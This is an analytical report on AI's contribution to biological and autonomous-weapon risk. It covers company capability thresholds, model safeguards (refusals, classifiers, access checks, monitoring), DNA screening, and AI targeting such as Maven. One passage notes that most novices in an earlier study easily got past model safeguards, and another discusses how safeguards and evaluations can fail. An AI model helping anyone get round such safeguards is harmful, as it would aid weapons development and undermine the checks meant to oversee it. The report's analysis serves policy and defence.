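Suppose two-thirds of experts take between half and twice the typical time to complete a task, and AI reduces the time by 30 per cent. A trial that compared one group using AI with another working without it would need roughly 120 experts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A trial in which each expert did one task with AI and a similar one without it would need only about 25, if two-thirds of the experts had times on the two tasks that differed by less than a factor of 1.8, apart from the effect of AI. The hard part would be finding equally difficult tasks and preventing what experts learn from the AI in one task from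 helping them in the next.

The tasks would have to use harmless organisms, and participants should have agents and design tools as well as a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Separate measurements would show whether AI speeds up the stages that hold experts back or only those they already find easy.

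### How state programmes differ from lone attackers

A government that wants a biological weapon can hire specialists, build laboratories and run experiments for years. AI adds proportionally less to its abilities than to those of a lone attacker, who has almost none of these resources. But according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, automated laboratories and data that nobody else has. A state can also run experiments to produce missing data, so a lack of data may limit a large secret programme less than it limits public design tools.

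AI could make such a programme easier to hide by replacing staff who might reveal it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, defected to the United States in 1992 and described its work. If each of 1,000 people who know a programme's purpose has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. With 100 such people, it is under 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a state might value AI for this reason even if it taught the remaining scientists nothing.

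States also have more to lose. A contagious weapon could infect their own people, and an attack could bring retaliation, whereas a lone attacker may not care about either. Better AI might therefore lead states to build more harmful weapons without making them much more willing to use them. Among lone attackers, it would mainly affect how many people could try. Laboratory trials can help estimate that number, but they reveal little about secret state programmes. Evidence about those has to come from intelligence services, defectors and account records like those Anthropic published.

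## Whether company safeguards and DNA screening contain the risk

AI companies test how dangerous each new model's abilities are and, if necessary, add protections to try to keep it from helping attackers. Someone who gets good advice anyway still needs physical materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell. If an attack happens despite this, public health services can limit the harm. All of these defences have known weaknesses, so the risk depends largely on whether the same attackers can get past all of them.

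### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger protections. The company runs knowledge tests, expert exercises and sometimes trials with beginners. Staff then judge from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards before release or restricts who can use the model.

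The judgement leaves a lot of discretion, because no test score converts directly into a level of danger. Companies therefore sometimes act when they merely can't rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to the model's *System card*. This rule is cautious, but it lets a company treat a model as having crossed a threshold without having shown that the model could help someone make a weapon.

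Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2, for "chemical and biological". *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), explains that CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. A model crosses CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can do the work of the rare experts a team would need to develop one.

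OpenAI and Google have thresholds similar to Anthropic's. The table compares the three, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons | Can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons |
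| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to make known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | None |

The three lower thresholds are similar enough that a model that crosses one is probably close to crossing the others. The higher thresholds differ more. A system that ran an automated laboratory by itself could cross OpenAI's without making anyone more skilled, whereas Anthropic's depends on whether the model can replace scarce human experts.

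### Where the models stood in late 2026

Anthropic now routinely treats its strong models as having reached the lower threshold. It did so for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below its threshold, and added protections as a precaution.

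The higher threshold, CB-2, is harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it decided that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It decided "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either.

These decisions depend partly on wording that Anthropic changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets it only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it may have raised the threshold, because a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers sounds closer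 to crossing the old threshold than the new one.

Under a policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic also gives less weight to whether a model is over a threshold and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of a system card. This approach fits the evidence better, since danger does not begin at one exact level of ability, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a promise.

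In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, from people who had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific scenario with the model. None of their reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how original its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

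Other results from the same exercise are less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model, but such opinions are weak evidence, as they were for Mythos 5.1.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold. He complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed its conclusion, and he doubts that the company's method would predict a sudden jump.

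If poor judgement is the main thing holding models back, feasibility scores could stay low through several releases and then rise quickly once that weakness disappears. Someone might also find a better way to use a model after its release. The estimate of time saved may give an earlier warning, because it has already risen while the feasibility scores remain low.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that most of Anthropic's case for that model rested on exercises with human participants, which take too long to repeat for every new version. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold was from May 2026. They want new tests and independent assessment, which would help most with close decisions, because a company that wants to release its model is poorly placed to make them alone.

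### What the safeguards do

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals add little expense and work wherever the model runs, but the model has only the information the user provides, so a vaccine researcher's request and an attacker's may look identical.

Classifiers are separate programs that read conversations and step in when they detect a dangerous subject. On Claude Fable 5, a flagged biology question is sent to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a "fallback". Ordinary questions about health or schoolwork often triggered fallbacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change Anthropic made in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

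False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology question in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of dangerous questions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every dangerous question it caught. Reducing false alarms helps users a lot, but a company has to check that doing so doesn't make the classifier miss more dangerous questions.

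Access checks let a company give some people more help than others. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for biomedical research (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This arrangement spares legitimate scientists many refusals, but it also gives the most capable help to trained people with laboratories, who may be able to do the most with it. The checks can confirm their identity and workplace but not their intentions.

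Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can reveal a project that no single question would. It led Anthropic to block the scientists in the five cases described earlier. But monitoring can detect a project late, and in one of those cases weaker models had already helped for weeks.

Any of these safeguards can fail, and most novices in the computer-based study described earlier reported little difficulty getting past the ones they met.

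### The dispute over open-weight models

Classifiers, access checks and monitoring work only while a company controls the computers its model runs on, so they offer no protection once people download an open-weight model. Users can also retrain such a model to refuse fewer requests.

Reflection, which developed Beam, argues that open models let outside researchers find weaknesses and make AI safer, and that they spread AI's benefits more widely. It uses marginal risk to decide whether a release is acceptable. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model does not materially favour attackers or add to the threats from comparable open-weight models.

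This rating was based partly on the small trial of written virology plans described earlier. Ten participants used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, without knowing which model they had. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and the median was zero in both groups.

One Kimi user, who scored 56, accounts for almost all of the gap between the averages. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

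Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial is too small to show this. Even if a model enabled one novice in five to write a good plan, about 11 per cent of ten-person groups would contain no one who did. One user in ten reaching a score of 56 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it cannot measure uplift over ordinary search for either model.

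The comparison does support the narrower claim that Beam is unlikely to help novices much more than Kimi K3 does. Whether that justifies releasing Beam depends on the baseline. Reflection compares Beam with other open-weight models, so the level of ability it would accept rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. OpenAI's 2025 framework instead compared models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's captures gradual increases but not the effect of a single release.

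A regulator would need both comparisons. Blocking a single release may achieve little, but a rule that applied to all developers before the next increase in ability could keep that increase from becoming public. Such a rule would have to cover developers in several countries, so it would be much harder to secure than a promise from one company.

Open-weight releases also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. If open models match a closed model's biological abilities a year after its release, the safeguards have delayed wide access by about a year. That delay is useful if governments and companies use it to make materials harder to obtain and to improve defences against outbreaks.

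### DNA synthesis screening

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins and checks who the customer is. Neither check depends on which AI model the buyer used, so screening still works if every model's safeguards have failed.

The United States issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. People and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems,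 and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

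The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals do not have to comply with the screening policy. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut those that do. This gap is serious because lone attackers are unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy will protect against them only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers.

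Several biosecurity specialists welcome the policy but see other limits, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Scientists can also alter organisms without ordering new DNA.

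Congress could close the largest gap. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support one, because they would no longer have to compete with cheaper rivals that don't.

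Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers in the European Union to screen orders and customers if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. The rules would have little effect on suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

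In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. If both goals were met, and the 90 per cent applied only to suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would reach one that screens effectively about 72 per cent of the time.

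A determined attacker would not choose suppliers at random, so the real figure could be much lower. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers are weak. This secrecy helps, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether screening works. A law covering every supplier would reduce the need for secrecy.

AI may also make screening harder, because a newly designed sequence can differ from the known ones on a supplier's list. NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. The difficulty matters most with skilled attackers who can design and test something new, since a beginner trying to copy a known organism would still need known sequences.

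### Several layers of defence

The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting broadly agreed that safeguards on AI models are necessary but insufficient. They recommended further defences in the supply of DNA and other materials, and in detecting and responding to an outbreak.

Some arithmetic shows both the appeal of layers and a common mistake. If three layers each stop 70 per cent of attackers and fail independently, only 2.7 per cent get through. But suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each layer 80 per cent of the time, while the others pass each layer 24 per cent of the time. Each layer still stops about 70 per cent of attackers on average, but about 6 per cent now get through all three, and four-fifths of those are the skilled ones. Layers are therefore better at stopping beginners than trained scientists or states. (Forecasters' estimates of how much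 such measures would reduce the risk come later.)

RAND set out nine measures in August 2026, including controls on information and materials, earlier detection of misuse, and deterrence. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND would also restrict access to the biological data most open to misuse. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Guerra suggests tiered access so that legitimate scientists could still use sensitive data. But the checks would slow some useful research, and they would not restrict data that people have already copied.

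*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, with prevention, detection, response and attribution (identifying who was responsible). Someone who expects an attack to achieve little and to be traced back to them has less reason to attempt it. This prospect is more likely to influence a government than a lone attacker, for the reasons given earlier.

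Resilience measures such as disease surveillance, spare hospital capacity and rapid vaccine development would have large benefits even if they deterred nobody, because they also help against natural pandemics. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals for this reason, and calls DNA screening only one tool among many. A sceptic who thinks AI adds almost nothing to the danger can support this spending, but not limits on AI models.

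### When outbreak response comes too late

Resilience begins to help only after people have been exposed. Many governments aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. That would be too late if infections doubled every three days and nothing else slowed them, because the 33 doublings in that period would be enough for a single case to spread to everyone on Earth.

Slowing the spread can make a large difference. Suppose officials detect an outbreak at 100 infections, and cleaner indoor air, protective masks and isolation lengthen the doubling time to ten days. After 100 days, new infections would have grown about a thousandfold, to roughly 100,000. That would still be a disaster, but a vaccine could prevent most of the later harm. The measures have to be ready before an outbreak, because people cannot build stockpiles or improve ventilation in the first week.

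Early detection is difficult too. BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for biological agents, has had repeated false alarms from harmless, naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the false alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. The Federation's *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

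The objection is strongest for agents that do not spread from person to person, because most of the harm may come from the first exposure, before anyone notices the attack. Quick treatment can still save some victims, but preventing the attack matters more. For a contagious disease, good preparation could prevent far more deaths, because most people at risk would not yet be infected when officials detected the outbreak.

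## What AI contributes to autonomous weapons and who can build them

Company safeguards and DNA screening have little bearing on autonomous weapons, which armed forces and their suppliers develop fairly openly. Soldiers in Ukraine already use drones that AI steers into their targets, so this ability doesn't have to be inferred from test scores. It is much harder to find out how often software has chosen the target and whether AI has made attacks more or less accurate.

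Weapons that find their own targets are older than modern AI. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive at any air-defence radar it detects, according to a news article reprinted in Rešlová's ICRC casebook study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Few civilian objects emit a signal like an air-defence radar's. AI lets weapons look for things a camera can see, such as vehicles and people, which are much easier to misidentify. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, points out in the same article that a child does not carry a powerful radar, but that image software might mistake the child for a soldier.

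### Four contributions

AI's first contribution is recognising targets. Ukraine's long-range drones carry software that looks for military equipment in live video near the end of the flight, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Such software has been unreliable. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with moving vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The technology has improved since, but public sources do not give error rates for current systems.

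AI also lets a drone navigate when jamming has cut its radio link or satellite signal. The Ukrainian long-range drones do this by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures.

Coordinating many machines is less well documented. According to a United Nations report, some states have tested or fielded swarming systems, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* lists swarm attacks among the uses of armed drones in 2025. But people often call any large group of drones a swarm, even if each has its own pilot or follows a fixed route. In a true swarm, the machines share information and divide the work among themselves, and there is much less public evidence of armed forces fighting with true swarms than with large groups of drones.

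Finally, AI can help people write software or plan strikes before an attack. Military systems already help plan strikes on a large scale. LLMs can write code, but no public trial appears to have measured how much they help someone who could not otherwise build an autonomous weapon.

| Contribution | In use by late 2026 | Unproven or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets | Locking on to an object a person has picked; finding military equipment in video | Reliably telling fighters from civilians |
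| Navigating without a link | Flying by camera and stored images | Long searches over areas where civilians live |
| Coordinating many machines | Tests and some fielded systems | Large swarms that share out targets without human direction |
| Writing software and planning | Planning systems that suggest targets and ways to strike them | Large uplift for people with no technical skill |

### Libya and the problem of proof

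The best-known claim that a weapon hunted people by itself comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) and the accompanying report. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated during fighting near Tripoli in March 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives into its target. According to the panel, its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator.

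The panel's sentence covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons, and does not specify which caused casualties or whether any Kargu-2 attacked without a link to an operator. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the same fighting. Several news outlets went further than the panel and concluded that robots might have killed people autonomously for the first time. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn says the report "heavily implies" that machine-learning software was involved. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously, but adds that "we don't necessarily know if it was".

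The same difficulty will arise in most future cases. Kallenborn observes that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program controls it. Investigators can photograph the wreckage and the damage, but they would need the weapon's software records or an honest account from its operators to learn who chose the target, and the side that used it has little reason to provide either.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

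Ukraine offers much better evidence of AI inside weapons. Its Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have such technology. It also has an interest in advertising the country's arms industry, but other accounts agree that AI guidance in the last part of the flight has become common. Trench Art, a publication about the war, reports that small explosive drones began to get it at scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, which helped Ukrainian units keep striking through Russian jamming.

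CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI improves particular functions but does not make the whole system autonomous. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls the current stage "task-level autonomy". The CSIS paper also notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. So a Ukrainian announcement about autonomous systems may describe drones that a person steers most of the way.

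A drone that loses contact with its operator just before impact and completes the strike itself is a borderline case of an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer TAF Drones says its homing module takes over when jamming cuts communication and completes the strike without the operator, according to the Kyiv Post. The module can track a stationary target from up to 500 metres away, a distance a drone covers in 15 seconds at 120 kilometres an hour.

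If the operator chose a parked military truck as the target before the link to the drone failed, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person chose that truck and the software only tracks it. The operator can no longer call off the attack if a child walks up to the truck, but no one can call back an artillery shell in flight either.

The weapon is autonomous, however, if its software can replace the target. If the drone loses sight of the truck and searches for another vehicle that looks similar, nobody has chosen the second vehicle. Two otherwise identical drones could therefore be classified differently because of one software setting. Errors make classification harder still, as when the Lancet in the Russian footage hit something that neither its operator nor, presumably, its designers wanted it to hit.

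Long-range drones that look for military equipment at the end of the flight are harder to classify. Planners may pick one particular aircraft at an airfield for the software to find, or they may specify any aircraft there and let the software choose which one to attack. The UN expert group's understanding of its draft definition would cover the second kind of drone, because it picks particular objects within a class. Manufacturers and ministries seldom explain which kind they are describing.

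States disagree about cases near this line. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to require that a weapon identifies targets as well as selecting and engaging them, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could exclude too many weapons from the definition.

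In August 2026 UN News still called reports of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield "unconfirmed", according to Counter-IED Report's *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. That month the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). Both statements fit the evidence, since the parts needed to target people exist but there is no proof that anyone has used them that way without human choice. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons are already used against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but it worries that armed forces are relaxing those limits.

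### Maven and the speed of approval

The Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran, is a decision-support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The software company Palantir later took over the work.

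Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. It also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to attack and which munitions to use (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Personnel can plan in minutes what once took hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

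In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of starting the war on 28 February, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace works out at one target every 86 seconds. That alone doesn't show that nobody checked the targets, because many people can work in parallel and planners could have prepared many targets before the war. If 50 teams had worked around the clock, for example, each would have had 72 minutes per target. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small".

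A system still formally counts as decision support when its operator approves targets faster than anyone could check them, because a person makes the final decision. SIPRI (2025) warns that such an operator can become a "passive approver", and the ICRC similarly warns of rubber-stamping. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily.

Armed forces could measure when this happens. In an exercise, they could mix known errors, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, into the list of proposed targets and count how many the operators reject. Suppose operators catch 90 per cent of the errors with ten minutes per target but only 10 per cent with one minute. At the slower pace they are a real safeguard, and at the faster pace they are close to irrelevant. Such a test would tell a commander more than a rule that a human must approve every strike. (Public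 accounts of the Iran war do not appear to include any results of this kind.)

Poor checking may also be illegal even though the weapon is not autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that an armed force that chooses to shorten the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions. How much checking the law requires is an older dispute. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that many disagreements over how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons began as disagreements about the laws themselves (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, 2026).

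Faster decisions can lead to more mistaken strikes in total, even when AI makes each decision more accurate. If an armed force carries out 1,000 strikes and 2 per cent hit the wrong target, that is 20 mistaken strikes. If AI halves the error rate but the force carries out 3,000 strikes, there are 30.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and early reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), put the number at 175 or more.

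The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. The American military's preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible and found that old Defense Intelligence Agency information still showed the building as part of the base, according to a New York Times report summarised in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026).

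The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information. The school also had its own website.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ but are compatible. Semafor's sources blame people and outdated data. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Maven could have recommended the site because of an old database entry, passing on an error it did not create, and a person could then have approved it.

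A slower process might or might not have saved the school. The analyst's note went unused for more than six years, so time alone did not correct the record. But a planner with an hour to spare might have compared old and new satellite pictures or searched for the building online. Software can also compare pictures, but Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its investigation. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

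The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that treat Claude as central, because it is one part of a much larger system that dates from the 2010s. Forecast International also considers one widely repeated description of Claude's role inaccurate. An LLM inside such a system could rank targets, or it could only summarise documents or answer questions about them. No public evidence shows which of these Claude did for the Minab site, or whether it had any part in that strike.

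### Whether AI reduces or increases mistakes

Supporters of military AI argue that it should be compared with human decisions, which are often bad. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, noted in 2013 that if autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than people do, there might be a duty to use them.

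There is little evidence yet that AI targeting reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of the technology in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced it, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that better software automatically protects civilians.

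Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that error. He says militaries rarely ask for tools designed to prevent it. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that searches for reasons not to strike could be one of the more useful military applications of AI, as long as commanders don't respond by giving human reviewers even less time.

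### Armed groups and individuals

Myanmar is one of the best-documented cases of drones spreading beyond governments. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, UNIDIR, 2026) reports that non-State armed groups there have used drones at one of the highest rates for such groups in the world since the 2021 military coup. The study attributes the rapid spread to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised workshops and networks through which groups teach one another. Some of these drones have destroyed helicopters worth millions of dollars, according to ACLED, which records conflict events worldwide.

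Drones spread very differently from biological weapons. Groups with little money learned to use drones as weapons within a few years, partly because they could test one, see what went wrong and try again the same day. Sceptics about biological weapons stress that this cycle is slow and uncertain with a living organism.

By July 2025, however, Myanmar's army was rapidly catching up with the rebel groups in drone warfare. ACLED, in a report quoted in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), expected that the army might gain a clear lead that year. Cheap technology made the rebel groups more dangerous, but a government can buy drones and jammers in quantities they can't match.

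Most of this evidence concerns drones rather than autonomy. War on the Rocks describes Myanmar's resistance groups adapting cheap commercial drones and building simple ones of their own, which people can fly by remote control. Making such drones autonomous mainly requires software, which is easy to copy once written. Ukraine's experience suggests that making the software reliable is much harder. The country's developers include hundreds of companies, and they have constant feedback from the front and a great deal of combat video to learn from, but their pilots have still complained about the results.

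Explosives are another limit, because AI does not supply them. Fighters in a civil war can capture or buy them, but an individual in a peaceful country would have to obtain them despite monitoring by suppliers and police. Scale is a third limit, and autonomy makes more difference here. A group with three drones needs only three pilots and gains little from autonomy unless its opponent jams the radio link. A group with 300 drones might not be able to train enough pilots, so software that replaced them would remove that limit. Autonomy therefore probably helps organised groups with money and workshops more than it helps lone attackers, at least until reliable systems are sold openly.

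### Comparison with biological weapons

Outsiders can see autonomous weapons more easily than biological ones. Manufacturers advertise them, soldiers film them and attacks leave wreckage, whereas a biological weapons programme may look like ordinary research until somebody defects. But inspectors who opened a drone might still not know whether its software could choose targets, and its owner could add or remove that ability with an update after they left.

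The worst case for biological weapons is much larger than for autonomous weapons because a contagious organism spreads by itself, while killing twice as many people with drones takes about twice as many drones. Autonomous weapons can still fail on a large scale if thousands of them share the same faulty software, but commanders can stop launching them once they notice the fault, whereas nobody can recall a contagious organism once it is spreading.

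Harm from AI in conventional weapons is much more frequent, though, and should be measured by marginal risk. Many people killed by AI-guided drones would otherwise have faced artillery or human-piloted drones in the same battle. Counting all their deaths as effects of AI would exaggerate its contribution, but ignoring attacks that were possible only because software defeated jamming or planned strikes faster would understate it.

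For biological weapons, researchers have run controlled trials of how much AI helps beginners, but no publicly known attack shows whether those results carry over to real life. Autonomous weapons have been used widely in practice, but almost no controlled studies compare results with and without AI. This gap should be easier to close than the one for biological weapons. Without building anything new, armed forces could compare strikes planned with and without AI, and record how long people spent checking each target and how often they rejected the software's suggestion. Outsiders would learn the results only if governments published them.

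## The dispute over limits on autonomous weapons

The main proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons would ban some of them and regulate the rest. Opponents argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon and that each country can review its own weapons. Some add that it would be dangerous to stop building autonomous weapons while rivals continue.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for others

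The ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres want a binding treaty with two tiers, which the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes. The first tier would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. The second would permit other autonomous weapons but limit what types of target they could attack and where, when, for how long and on what scale armed forces could use them. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles would probably stay legal, but a drone that searched a town for men with rifles would not. About 30 countries have gone further and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in general.

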